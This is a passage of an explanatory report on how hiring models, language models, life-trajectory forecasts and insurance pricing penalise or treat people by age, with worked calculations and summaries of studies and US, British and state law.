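Hellman also considers accounts that look beyond statistics. On one account, a feature is a proxy if past injustice explains its link with the protected group. Postcodes can be proxies for race in this sense, but graduation year wouldn't be a proxy for age, because simple arithmetic explains the link. On another account, which US constitutional law adopts, a feature is a proxy only if someone uses it with the intention of selecting by the protected trait. A hiring model has no intentions, so graduation year would count only if the employer had chosen it to screen out older people. Hellman concludes that statistics can't determine whether a feature is a proxy. Calling a feature a proxy means claiming that people should treat using it like using the protected trait itself, and whether they should depends on why the law protects that trait.

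Another objection to any broad definition is that almost every useful feature correlates with age, including seniority, salary, professional certificates and health. A rule against every correlated feature would leave employers with little to judge applicants by and insurers with little to base prices on.

One reply is to require more than correlation before calling a feature a proxy. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) looks for parts of a model that correlate closely with the protected trait and also influence the model's output. By that test, a feature that correlates with age but barely affects the score is harmless. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, suggests that lawmakers could cap how much proxy power a model may have and adjust the caps as courts learn more. Both approaches treat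 proxy use as a matter of degree, so somebody still has to choose the limit.

Another reply is to sort the features by their relevance to the job. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) splits the effect of a protected trait on a résumé's score into a part that runs through qualifications, which the law may allow, and a part that runs through stand-ins such as names and addresses, which it may not. It counts years of experience as a qualification. That is reasonable for race or sex, but for age it would excuse the whole penalty in the calculation above, since all of it runs through experience. The paper notes that the features could be sorted in other ways. Its dataset stops at age 44, so it can't show how a screening model treats a 58-year-old.

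### Language models and indirect signs of age

The calculation applies to a model trained on one employer's records. A general-purpose language model's behavior comes from enormous amounts of text and later training by its developer, so researchers have to test how it responds to a graduation date.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models by having each choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, most of which require a degree. They changed one applicant's graduation date to suggest an age of either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58, varied the name to suggest race and gender, and listed that applicant first in half the trials. In the versions that developers release for ordinary use, all ten models chose the older applicant less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

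Most of this penalty seems to arise late in development. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then give it further training, called post-training, so that it follows instructions and produces useful answers. On average, post-training lowered the older applicants' callback rate by 3.6 percentage points, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point gap. In one family of models whose intermediate versions were available, the bias came from training on example answers. The same stage produced the largest improvement in choosing applicants whose skills and past jobs matched the vacancy.

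The models also tended to reject the same people. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time, which happened to 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model would therefore have gained less by applying to an employer with a different model.

These results contrast with those of Guey and colleagues, who found that models' stated opinions favoured older workers, though the two studies mostly used different models. Age may not be the only reason for the penalty. Changing the graduation date did not change the applicant's job titles or skills, so the older applicant had taken at least 10 years longer to reach the same point, and the models may have been penalising slow progress. The models were also small enough to run on a single chip, and employers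 may use much stronger ones.

Writing style can reveal age too. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and added the same question to the end of each, such as what starting salary the user should expect given a stated job, education and work history. Both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, recommended lower starting salaries when the earlier conversation came from an older person. Some users may have mentioned their age, and the researchers didn't separate those conversations from the rest. The result still matters for employers that screen applicants by chatbot, because removing dates from a résumé would leave the applicant's own sentences unchanged.

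*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compared how much weight four language models and an ordinary statistical regression gave to such clues. Each had to decide which of two simulated patients needed care more urgently. Some data fields varied with a hidden group, and Wu and Xiao controlled how much those fields revealed about a patient's true risk. When the fields revealed nothing, the regression learned from 80 examples to ignore them. The language models saw the same examples, yet switching a patient's fields to the other group's values changed their chance of choosing that patient by 21 to 29 percentage points.

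The models also failed to adjust when the fields became informative. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the effect was 24 points when it should have been zero, and 21 points when the regression gave 23. An audit that recorded only whether the decision changed would not have distinguished these two cases.

The problem arose partly because the fields looked like scales. When Wu and Xiao replaced labels running from level 1 to level 4 with arbitrary two-letter codes containing the same information, the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 8.6 points to about zero. It also fell in GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.7-max, but the result for DeepSeek was too uncertain to show whether it fell there. Graduation year and years of experience are also ordered numbers, so language models may give them too much weight in hiring, but the experiment didn't test hiring or age.

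### What masking a résumé removes

Masking means removing personal details from an application before a person or model evaluates it. Eightfold (2021), which sells hiring software, describes two steps in its patent. The software first removes identifying details such as the name and street address, then removes or replaces data that could bias the result by gender, age or race.

A later study by the company's own staff shows that clues to age can remain after personal details are removed. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) ran about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs through software that removes names, locations and phone numbers. Their sample of the processed text still describes someone with "over a decade of experience" and lists skills including Caffe, a machine-learning tool that was popular in the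 mid-2010s and that newer tools have largely replaced. The researchers instructed the language models to consider how long candidates had held relevant roles and to give recent experience more weight. They also told the models not to judge candidates on seven protected traits, which did not include age.

The study measured the adverse impact ratio for race and gender but not for age. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. After masking, the lowest ratio for any racial group was between 0.64 and 0.81 across the language models, and 0.957 for Eightfold's own product. These gaps show that hiding names doesn't guarantee similar selection rates across groups, but they don't prove that masking failed, because they could reflect differences in the candidates' qualifications as well as leftover clues.

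Keita and colleagues provide more direct evidence, again on gender. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect on a model's salary estimates, that effect accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap between men and women. The rest came from descriptions such as "understanding" or "technical", which a tool that deletes only names and pronouns would leave in place. Some descriptions also suggest age. Research that Derous and Decoster cite found that people associate making decisions quickly with youth and understanding other people's views with being older.

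One experiment directly tested hiding applicants' ages, though with human recruiters. Each recruiter rated four equally qualified men for a project manager job. Half the recruiters saw dates of birth and half didn't, and the men's names and hobbies suggested different ages.

| Name | Hobbies | Average suitability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Young-sounding | Modern | 3.79 |
| Old-sounding | Modern | 3.54 |
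| Old-sounding | Old-fashioned | 3.32 |
| Young-sounding | Old-fashioned | 3.21 |

Hiding the date of birth did not noticeably reduce the penalty for old-sounding names or old-fashioned hobbies. It slightly lowered everyone's ratings, perhaps because Belgian recruiters expect to see the date and wonder why it is missing. Hobbies mattered far more than names, but they may suggest more than age. The modern hobbies included serving on a lifeboat crew, which an employer might admire at any age. An old-sounding name also helped applicants with old-fashioned hobbies.

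Applicants also remove signs of age from their own résumés. Fortune (2026) reports that job seekers in their thirties and forties are cutting their work history to the past ten years, while many companies still require a graduation year. The cuts remove some dates, but a résumé that starts with a senior job still suggests earlier work.

An employer could also mask job titles, skills and years of experience. In the calculation above, that would remove the feature through which the model penalised older applicants. It would also remove the evidence that experience provides of a person's ability to do the work, so the model could no longer give the bookkeeper credit for 35 years in the job.

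## How do forecasts of careers and health penalise age?

Forecasts of careers and health penalise age mainly because older people tend to have fewer working years left and more physical wear. A trajectory model forecasts how a person's work, health or behaviour will develop over years. An employer might use one to estimate how long an applicant will stay, and an insurer to estimate when a customer will become unable to work. Such a model can rank a 60-year-old below a 30-year-old even if no prejudiced recruiter influenced its training data, because the outcome its developer chose to predict depends on age.

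### The choice of horizon

A forecast's horizon is the length of time it covers. Suppose an employer scores applicants by how long they will probably stay. A 30-year-old has a 15% chance of leaving each year, while a 60-year-old has only an 8% chance but will retire at 65.

The 30-year-old's chance of still being employed after k years is 0.85^k. The 60-year-old's is 0.92^k for the first five years and zero after that. Adding up the chances at the end of each year gives the score. Over five years, the 30-year-old scores

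0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + 0.85⁴ + 0.85⁵ = 3.15,

and the same sum with 0.92 gives the 60-year-old 3.92.

| Horizon | 30-year-old's score | 60-year-old's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.57 | 1.77 |
| 5 years | 3.15 | 3.92 |
| 7 years | 3.85 | 3.92 |
| 8 years | 4.12 | 3.92 |
| 10 years | 4.55 | 3.92 |

The older applicant ranks higher when the forecast covers five years and lower when it covers ten. The ranking reverses between the seventh and eighth years, although neither applicant has changed. The employer chose the length of the forecast, perhaps without noticing that this would decide which age group ranked higher. If training a new employee pays for itself within two years, the employer has little reason to count years six to ten.

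The ten-year score also assumes that the older applicant will retire at 65. Someone with the same 8% yearly chance of leaving who intended to work until 70 would score 6.50 and easily outrank the 30-year-old. Applying the usual retirement age to everyone is a form of statistical discrimination, and it affects the score only when the forecast extends past that age.

In insurance, the contract usually determines how far ahead the insurer must forecast. A one-year motor policy requires a forecast of the next year's claims, while a disability policy may require one that extends to the customer's retirement. An older customer is more likely to become disabled in any one year but has fewer years left to claim, so a longer forecast can narrow the gap in predicted claims between age groups.

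### Wear that builds up over a career

Age can also enter a forecast as accumulated damage. The bricklayer simulation by Maass and Janzen shows how, although they built it to study a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The problem is that the program may choose actions that bring high rewards now but cause harm decades later.

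The simulated bricklayer starts work at 16 and can continue until 65. For each year, the program divides the bricklayer's time among seven activities and sets how hard the bricklayer works at each. Laying blocks produces the most output and does the most damage. A career ends early if block laying averages less than 15% of working time over five years, since the worker then no longer counts as a bricklayer.

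In Maass and Janzen's simulations, a standard learning program never kept a bricklayer working until 65. The careers ended at an average age of 27.8, always because the bricklayer was laying too few blocks. When the researchers fixed how the bricklayer divided the time, every career lasted until 65. But in eight of ten training runs, the program had the bricklayer work at full effort from the start, which left the meniscus (the cartilage that cushions the knee) at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is undamaged. The best plan, which the researchers calculated separately, left it at 0.79.

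The part that matters for age discrimination is the equation for knee damage, D, which runs from 0 to 1. With the result kept within that range, the damage next year is

D + 0.083 × load × b(BMI) × m(M)^1.3 − r(age).

The load combines the stress, strain and shear that the year's work puts on the knee. The body-mass term is b(BMI) = 1 + 0.07 × max(0, BMI − 22), so each point of body mass index (BMI) above 22 adds 7% of the damage that the same load would cause at a BMI of 22 or below. The meniscus term is m(M) = 1/(0.45 + 0.55M), where M is the condition of the meniscus. It equals 1 for an undamaged meniscus and rises as the meniscus wears.

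The last term, recovery, is r(age) = 0.015 × max(0, 1 − (age − 30)/50). A 30-year-old's knee recovers by 0.015 a year, a 60-year-old's by 0.006, and an 80-year-old's not at all. Age also appears in a second equation, in which the meniscus wears out faster from 45 onwards. By 65, the same work wears it 50% faster than before 45.

The table shows how much meniscus damage workers with a load of 0.3 and no existing damage would each develop in a year.

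| Age | BMI 22 | BMI 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 60 | 0.019 | 0.033 |

For the same work, the slimmer 60-year-old adds almost twice as much damage as the slimmer 30-year-old. But the heavier 30-year-old adds more than the slimmer 60-year-old, so a ranking based on this equation would not depend on age alone.

An employer could use the same structure to rank applicants by expected wear. In the simulation, a bricklayer's output stays normal until knee damage passes 0.30, then falls to about half at 0.5. The employer could therefore estimate how many years each applicant has before output starts to fall. With a BMI of 22 and a load of 0.3, and ignoring wear to the meniscus, a 30-year-old with undamaged knees has 23 years. A 50-year-old who started the same work at 30 with undamaged knees has three. The ranking would put the 30-year-old far ahead, even though both would produce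 the same amount today.

A 50-year-old who had spent those 20 years at a desk and had undamaged knees would have 17 years. To tell the two 50-year-olds apart without a medical examination, an employer would have to guess the condition of their knees from age and work history. The learning program in the simulation has a similar problem. It never receives the damage figure, only a signal resembling pain, which carries little information until damage reaches about 0.3.

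Maass and Janzen did not test the equation on real workers. Its parameters come from published medical studies, so it may describe typical bricklayers reasonably well but be wrong about many individuals. Older workers may also adapt. *Evolving Afferent Architectures* (Maass, Janzen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier simulation study, found that agents with a learned warning signal became more cautious with age and took 23% fewer high-risk actions. If real bricklayers do the same, a forecast that assumes they work at 55 as they did at 25 will overstate their wear.

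### What life2vec's 78% means

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a trajectory model trained on the records of real people in Danish national registers. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. An event might be a salary payment, with the job and the town, or a hospital diagnosis. From events between 2008 and 2015, life2vec predicted who would die in the following four years.

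Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was more than 78% accurate. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), the research group behind the model, explained how it calculated this figure. The test covered people aged 35 to 65, more than 95% of whom survived, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would have been over 95% accurate. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy as if half the people in the test had died. On this measure, a random guess scores 50%, and life2vec scored 78.8%.

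With a score of 78.8%, the model could still be wrong about roughly four in five of the people it expects to die. Suppose 400 people in a group of 10,000 die. A model would score 78.8% if it identified 69.6% of the deaths and 88% of the survivors, a split that roughly fits the study's other accuracy measures. It would correctly flag 278 people who die and wrongly flag 1,152 who survive.

Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke University, told Scientific American that she would not quit her job because of a prediction from life2vec. The actuarial scientist Michael Ludkovski said that actuaries give people a risk score and account for its uncertainty, which life2vec does not do in the same way. An insurer needs a probability to set a premium, not just a label of "dead" or "alive".

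The accuracy of life2vec came mostly from information other than age. In the supplement to the published paper, Savcisens and colleagues report that a simple model using only age and sex scored 55.5%, barely better than guessing. Detailed personal records can therefore distinguish between people of the same age by their risk of death, at least before 70. A version of life2vec without health records still scored 76.4%, which suggests that an employer could learn a good deal about people's health from their work histories. However, both this version and the full model received each person's birth year and age at each event, so the results do not show how well life2vec would have done without that information.

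Life2vec also performed worse for older people and for deaths further in the future, the cases in which a long-term forecast would harm older applicants most. Savcisens and colleagues did not intend the model for judging individuals, and access to it is restricted.

### Predicting the next event in a life

A newer model, *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), forecasts careers and family life as well as deaths. The researchers described the lives of 65,606 people from a long-running German survey in ordinary words, then trained an existing language model further on these descriptions. The model can predict a person's next recorded event or write out a forecast of the rest of their life, including job changes, illnesses and retirement.

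LifeSentence predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time. It got both the type and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. When the researchers specified which event to expect, its prediction of the timing was off by 4.2 years on average. For the 60-year-old applicant in the horizon example, that error is nearly as long as the whole remaining career.

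If the survey had no record of someone retiring early, Liu and colleagues entered a retirement at 67 in the data used to train LifeSentence. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in research data, but a model trained on it will learn that people stop work at 67, including some who may have carried on. LifeSentence also predicts a single future for each person, without reliably indicating how uncertain it is. Liu and colleagues say this must change before anyone applies such a model to individuals.

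### How predictable are individual lives?

The results of life2vec and LifeSentence contrast with those of *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes for the children and their families six years later. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and scored the best one by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone.

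The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. For the median outcome, added complexity raised R² by only 0.01 over a simple model that used one piece of information. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as a teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

This does not show that the careers of 58-year-olds are equally unpredictable. The study mostly concerned teenagers, and outcomes about their parents were easier to predict, with a median R² of 0.11 against 0.02 for outcomes about the teenagers. Its sample was about 2,100 families, whereas life2vec used data on millions of people. Cantrell and colleagues also tested only standard methods, not newer ones such as those behind life2vec.

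The studies conflict less than they appear to, because their headline numbers measure different things. In the example of 10,000 people, suppose the model gives everyone it flags a 19.4% risk of death and everyone else a 1.4% risk, which are the true rates in the two groups. Its accuracy on the balanced test is still 78.8%, but its R² is only about 0.10. A model can be quite good at separating higher-risk from lower-risk people and still be unable to predict what will happen to any one of them.

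### Why a weak forecast relies more on age

It might seem that poor predictions would make age less important. They can do the opposite, because a model with little useful information about a person falls back on the average for people like them. In a simple statistical model, the most accurate forecast is

group average + w × (personal evidence − group average),

where w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the personal evidence is.

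Suppose younger applicants stay six years on average and older ones four. Two applicants, one from each group, have equally good records that suggest a stay of eight years.

| Reliability of the personal evidence (w) | Forecast for the younger applicant | Forecast for the older applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.8 years | 7.6 years | 0.2 years |
| 0.5 | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 1.0 year |
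| 0.1 | 6.2 years | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |

The gap equals (1 − w) times the difference between the group averages. Although their records are equally good, the two applicants get almost the same forecast only when the evidence is reliable, and very different ones when it is unreliable. A model trained to minimise its errors will produce this gap without being instructed to. An age-blind model can produce it too, by relying on the average for people with the same proxies for age.

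Cantrell and colleagues give an example involving sex instead of age. The best single predictor of a teenager's height was their sex, which gave an R² of 0.33. Adding the child's height at nine, relative to other children, raised the R² to 0.62. Without the earlier measurement, a model would have to predict much the same height for a tall girl as for any other girl.

Forecasts penalise age only when average outcomes differ between age groups. If neither age nor anything else predicts an outcome, everyone gets the same forecast and no age group is disadvantaged. But age helps predict how much longer a person will work, even when the rest of their record doesn't, because most people eventually retire.

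This creates a dilemma for anyone trying to protect older applicants. Hiding an applicant's job titles and skills makes the personal evidence less reliable, which can increase the influence of any remaining sign of age. Collecting more evidence, such as a knee scan or a test of biological age, could reduce the model's reliance on age, but it would also give the employer or insurer sensitive health information, which could leave people in poor health worse off.

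### How earlier rejections affect later forecasts

More evidence about an individual doesn't help if earlier age discrimination has shaped it. In the American correspondence experiment described earlier, employers called back 14.4% of the youngest women who applied for administrative jobs and 7.6% of the oldest. Suppose one woman from each group applies for one job a week, and each application has her group's chance of a callback. After 12 weeks, the chance of having received no callback is 15% for the younger woman and 39% for the older woman.

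If a trajectory model treats a three-month employment gap as a sign of an unstable career, it will give lower scores to many more older women than younger ones. This can happen even without age data, because the gaps already reflect how employers responded to age. A lower score then leads to more rejections and a longer gap.

LifeSentence provides some evidence that past job losses would influence such a forecast. When Liu and colleagues hid the end of a past job from a person's history, the model's accuracy in predicting the next event fell by about 22% of its original level. Only hiding a retirement reduced accuracy more. The ends of jobs therefore help to predict what happens next, but this result does not show how much of their predictive value comes from employers' reluctance to hire people who are out of work.

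Rejection by employers can also distort retirement records. In LifeSentence's data, retirement begins in the first year a person reported receiving a pension. Someone who claimed a pension at 62 because no employer would hire them looks the same as someone who wanted to stop working. A model trained on both will learn that people of that age leave work early, and an employer that uses it will have another reason not to hire them.

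The usual accuracy tests can't detect this problem. Suppose a model predicts that the 58-year-old bookkeeper will stop working within two years. Employers reject the bookkeeper because of the prediction, and the bookkeeper gives up and retires at 60. The forecast then counts as correct, though it helped cause the outcome. Hiring some applicants at random, as suggested earlier, would help show whether people like the bookkeeper would otherwise have kept working.

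### Effects of age, birth cohort and period

Forecasts can also penalise older people for differences that ageing did not cause. An age effect, such as slower recovery from injury, comes from ageing. A cohort effect comes from experiences shared by people born around the same time, who may have learned the same software at school or smoked at similar rates. A period effect comes from events, such as a recession or a pandemic, that influence people of all ages in the same years.

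Suppose that in 2026 60-year-olds are less skilled with a certain program than 30-year-olds. If the gap is an age effect, the 30-year-olds will lose some of their skill by 2056. If it is a cohort effect, because only the younger group learned the program at school, that group may keep its skill. Data from a single year cannot show which explanation is right.

More years of data help but don't fully solve the problem, because a person's age always equals the current year minus their birth year. Suppose insurance claims cost €10 more for each extra year of age, and this pattern is the same every year. Ageing may add €10 a year to each person's costs. But it may also add nothing, if rising prices add €10 a year for everyone and people born each year cost €10 less than those born the year before. Both explanations fit the past perfectly, but if prices stopped rising, a customer's costs would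 keep growing with age under the first and stay flat under the second.

Savcisens and colleagues gave life2vec each person's birth year, the date of each event and the person's age at the time. But the data covered only eight years. Someone born in 1957 appears in the data only in their fifties, so the model could learn about people in their early sixties only from those born earlier. The researchers say they cannot guarantee its performance after 2020, partly because of COVID. Cantrell and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training and testing their models on children born at about the same time, but note that a model in real use would probably do worse.

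LifeSentence was about equally accurate for people born in each decade from the 1930s to the 2000s, but past accuracy doesn't show how a change in the rules will affect people who haven't retired yet. Germany, for example, is gradually raising its normal pension age from 65 to 67. An employer that trained a model on earlier retirements would underestimate how long today's 60-year-olds will stay. In the horizon example, moving the 60-year-old applicant's retirement from 65 to 67 raises their ten-year score from 3.92 to 5.08, back above the 30-year-old's 4.55.

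## When is it fair to price insurance by age?

Pricing insurance by age is easiest to defend when the difference in premiums between age groups matches the difference in their expected claims, and people are free not to buy the insurance. It is harder to defend when the law requires people to buy the insurance, or when some other fact about them would predict their claims just as well.

### How claims vary with age

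Life insurance is the simplest case, because a one-year policy pays a fixed sum if the customer dies. The table shows the actuarially fair premium for $100,000 of cover, based on US death rates for 2023 from the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*.

| Age | Men: chance of dying within a year | Men: fair premium | Women: chance of dying within a year | Women: fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
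| 30 | 0.21% | $209 | 0.09% | $88 |
| 45 | 0.39% | $393 | 0.22% | $219 |
| 60 | 1.13% | $1,134 | 0.69% | $692 |
| 75 | 3.38% | $3,380 | 2.38% | $2,385 |

A 60-year-old man is 5.4 times as likely to die within the year as a 30-year-old man, and for women the ratio is 7.9. These ratios are for the whole population, and people who buy life insurance may be healthier, since insurers often ask about health before selling a policy.

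Young drivers cost more to insure than older ones. *Young Drivers* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives these 2024 rates of drivers involved in fatal crashes per 100,000 licence holders.

| Age | All drivers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 39.2 | 56.7 | 20.3 |
| 25–34 | 27.2 | 40.3 | 13.8 |
| 45–54 | 20.5 | 31.5 | 9.7 |
| 65 and over | 15.6 | 23.5 | 8.4 |

Fatal crashes are only a rough guide to what an insurer will pay, because most claims are for something less serious. *Older drivers*, Cox's summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that drivers aged 65 to 69 make the fewest damage claims per insured vehicle. Claim rates rise after about age 70 but stay much lower than those of the youngest drivers.

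The rate of fatal crashes per mile is a poor guide to what the 72-year-old driver from the first example will cost an insurer in damage to other people's cars. The rate starts to increase at about age 70, but older people drive less, and they do much of their driving in towns, where crashes are more frequent per mile. They are also more likely to die in a crash of a given severity. Of the people killed in 2023 in crashes involving a driver aged 70 or over, 57% were the older drivers themselves.

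Actuarial fairness is the principle that differences in premiums should match differences in expected claims. Insurers argue that ignoring it makes some customers pay for others. When members of Congress proposed banning many of the factors used to price car insurance in 2025, Jimi Grande of NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, objected that without predictive factors "safer drivers are forced to subsidize coverage for riskier drivers".

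But actuarial fairness doesn't determine which factors an insurer should use. Two customers might have actuarially fair premiums of 100 and 300 if age is a rating factor, but 200 each if it isn't, because they then belong to the same group. Either way, the premium matches the expected claims of the customer's group, so including age needs a further argument. The usual one is about how customers respond when premiums don't depend on age.

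### What happens when everyone pays the same price

Suppose an insurer has 100 younger customers with expected claims of 100 each, and 100 older customers with expected claims of 300 each. If it charges everyone 200, it collects 40,000, which is what it expects to pay out.

People will usually pay somewhat more than their expected claims to avoid the risk of a large loss. Suppose the younger customers would pay up to 150, so they all leave when the price is 200. The insurer now collects 20,000 from the older customers and expects to pay them 30,000, so it has to raise the price to 300. The older customers then pay what they would have paid under age-based pricing. The younger ones have no cover, although both they and the insurer would have gained from a policy priced between 100 and 150.

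At a given price, people with high expected claims are more eager to buy insurance, which raises the average cost of covering those who buy it. Economists call this adverse selection. It can happen gradually if customers differ in how much they are willing to pay.

| Younger customers who have left | Price needed to cover claims |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| A quarter | 214 |
| Half | 233 |
| Three quarters | 260 |
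| All | 300 |

Each price increase gives the remaining younger customers more reason to leave, but the process stops if enough of them value the cover at more than the new price.

Competition makes the problem worse. If a rival uses age and offers younger customers a price of 120, they will switch even if they would otherwise have paid 200. So an insurer can't safely stop using age unless its rivals do too. Banning all insurers from using age removes this threat, though people can still go without cover.

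Charging all ages the same price is especially risky in life insurance, because customers choose how much cover to buy. If equal numbers of 30-year-old and 60-year-old men each bought $100,000 of cover, the single price would be $671. If the 60-year-olds bought twice as much because the price was cheap for them, it would have to rise to $825 per $100,000, almost four times the fair premium for a 30-year-old.

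American health insurance may offer a recent example of adverse selection. The *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the federal agency that runs the main public health programmes, projected that the number of people buying their own cover would fall 12.3% in 2026, after temporary subsidies expired. *Affordable Care Act Insurers Want More Premium Increases as Enrollment Sags* (Spears, 2026) reports that in July insurers in 16 states and the District of Columbia asked regulators for a median premium increase of 14% for 2027. Healthier people may have left first, raising the average cost of insuring those who stayed. But more expensive medical care would also raise premiums, so separating the two causes requires data on who left.

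### Arguments against pricing by age

One objection, based on solidarity between ages, is that everyone should share the cost of illness, which becomes more common as people grow old. The complete-life view discussed earlier gives this idea some support. Someone who spends 20 years in the younger group of the example and 20 in the older group pays 8,000 in total, whether the price depends on age (20 × 100 + 20 × 300) or is the same for everyone (40 × 200). The single price only moves part of the cost to an earlier stage of life, which helps people whose income falls when they retire.

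The totals differ for people who die young, because they pay the higher early price but never benefit from the lower later one. They also differ when the rules change. Someone who paid 100 a year when young and 200 after a ban on age-based pricing pays 6,000 in total, while a customer who reaches the older group just as the government repeals the ban pays 10,000. In motor insurance, solidarity would also require older people to subsidise younger ones, which supporters of solidarity may find less appealing.

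A second objection is that nobody can control their age. The U.S. Treasury calls age a "proxy factor" in motor insurance, meaning one that may be beyond the customer's control or may not seem directly related to driving hazards. North Carolina acted on a similar idea in 1975, when it banned rating by age and sex. Rates there depend more on violations and accidents, according to the North Carolina Center for Public Policy Research's *Classifying by Driving Record* (2017). For example, a hit-and-run that injures or kills someone brings a 450% surcharge.

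But a driving record gives an insurer little information at first. A driver with an 8.67% chance of a claim each year, the average in the motor data mentioned earlier, has a 76% chance of a clean record after three years. A driver with twice that annual risk has a 56% chance. If the two types were equally common, 43% of the drivers with clean records would be the riskier type. Similarly, NHTSA reports that 63% of the young drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had no previous driving record. As in the career forecasts above, the group average is more useful when evidence about the person is weak.

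The objection that people can't control their age would also rule out pricing many other risks. People don't choose an inherited disease, and many can't afford to move from a street where car theft is common. Anyone who thinks insurers may price these risks needs a different reason to exclude age.

Rates also vary widely within each age group. In NHTSA's figures, women aged 15 to 20 had a rate of 20.3, lower than the rate for men of any age, including men over 65. A price based on age but not sex would treat these women as if they had their age group's average rate of 39.2, almost twice their own. A device that records speed and braking could separate careful drivers from reckless ones more directly, but drivers would lose some privacy.

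Insurers can reply that risk varies within every rating group, which is a reason to add better information before removing age. If they stopped using age, a careful 19-year-old would pay less, but so would a reckless one, and a careful 50-year-old would pay more.

The last objection concerns compulsory cover. According to the *Prohibit Auto Insurance Discrimination Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, every state except New Hampshire requires motor insurance. A 19-year-old who needs a car to get to work can't refuse a high price by going without insurance. The argument is that if the state punishes people for not buying cover, it shouldn't let insurers charge them more for a trait they can't change.

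Making insurance compulsory also weakens the main argument for pricing by age. If everyone in the example has to buy, the younger customers can't leave and a price of 200 covers the claims. Some adverse selection remains, because people can drive uninsured, buy only the legal minimum or give up their cars. At that price, insurers would gain 100 on each younger customer and lose 100 on each older one, so they would have reason to advertise to the young and turn the old away. Governments can respond by forbidding insurers to refuse customers and by moving money from insurers with low-cost customers to those with high-cost ones.

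A single price still has drawbacks when cover is compulsory. Low-risk people pay more, including those who are poor, and lower premiums for teenagers may lead more of them to drive. A government that mainly wants cover to be affordable could subsidise it from taxes and let insurers keep pricing by age.

### Limits on age in US health and motor insurance

Under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, insurers may vary the price of a plan for individuals and small employers only by age, tobacco use, area and whether the plan covers a family (U.S. Code, *Fair health insurance premiums*). They may charge one adult no more than three times as much as another because of age.

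States can set stricter limits. As of December 2021, CMS's *Market Rating Reforms* listed a ratio of 1 to 1 (no age pricing) in New York and Vermont, and apparently 2 to 1 in Massachusetts. Suppose the oldest adults cost an insurer 500 each and the youngest 100, there are equal numbers of both, and nobody drops coverage. With a limit of c to 1, the youngest each pay 600/(1 + c).

| Limit on age differences | Youngest adults pay | Oldest adults pay |
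|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 500 |
| 3 to 1 | 150 | 450 |
| 2 to 1 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 to 1 | 300 | 300 |

The short list of permitted factors also prevents insurers from replacing age with proxies such as credit history or years since graduation. Insurers don't choose how steeply premiums rise with age either, because the federal government or the state sets a standard age curve. An insurer could use a predictive model to forecast its total costs, but not to set an individual customer's premium.

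Motor insurance has no equivalent federal limit, and states differ widely. Hawaii's statute *Discriminatory practices prohibited* bars insurers from basing rates, directly or indirectly, on age or length of driving experience. The ban also covers decisions to refuse customers. In 2004 a court upheld a $3,000 fine against an insurer that had improperly rejected an application.

North Carolina also bans direct and indirect use of age, but it treats experience differently. The General Assembly's *Classifications and Safe Driver Incentive Plan for nonfleet private passenger motor vehicle* permits surcharges on new drivers. The state extended the limit on these surcharges from the first three years of driving to the first eight for anyone first licensed from July 2025. Someone who gets a licence at 17 can now pay extra until 25, with a possible discount after three years without an accident or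 conviction. Experience is a real risk factor, and a person who learns to drive at 40 pays the surcharge too. But most new drivers are young, so the rule brings back much of the age difference that the ban removed.

Other states protect only older drivers. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Standards applicable to making and use of rates* forbids grouping drivers by age except to give a 25% discount to drivers aged 65 and over who qualify for the lowest ordinary rate. Louisiana forbids insurers to raise a liability premium solely because the customer has reached 65, and the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 168 (HB 258)* (2025) describes penalties that took effect in August 2025. Cox's figures suggest that risk wouldn't justify an increase at exactly 65, since claims are lowest from 65 to 69, but they give less support to applying either rule at 80.

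### Britain, the European Union and Canada

British law gives insurers much more freedom. When the government extended the ban on age discrimination to services in 2012, it added an exception for financial firms to the Equality Act. *Financial services*, the government's guide to the change, explains that firms may still use age to assess risk, set prices and decide which parts of the market to enter. A travel insurer can therefore choose not to serve people over 80. If a firm uses age to assess a customer's risk, it must use information that is relevant to that risk and comes from a source it can reasonably rely on. That condition applies only to assessing risk, so it doesn't clearly prevent an age-related charge unrelated to risk.

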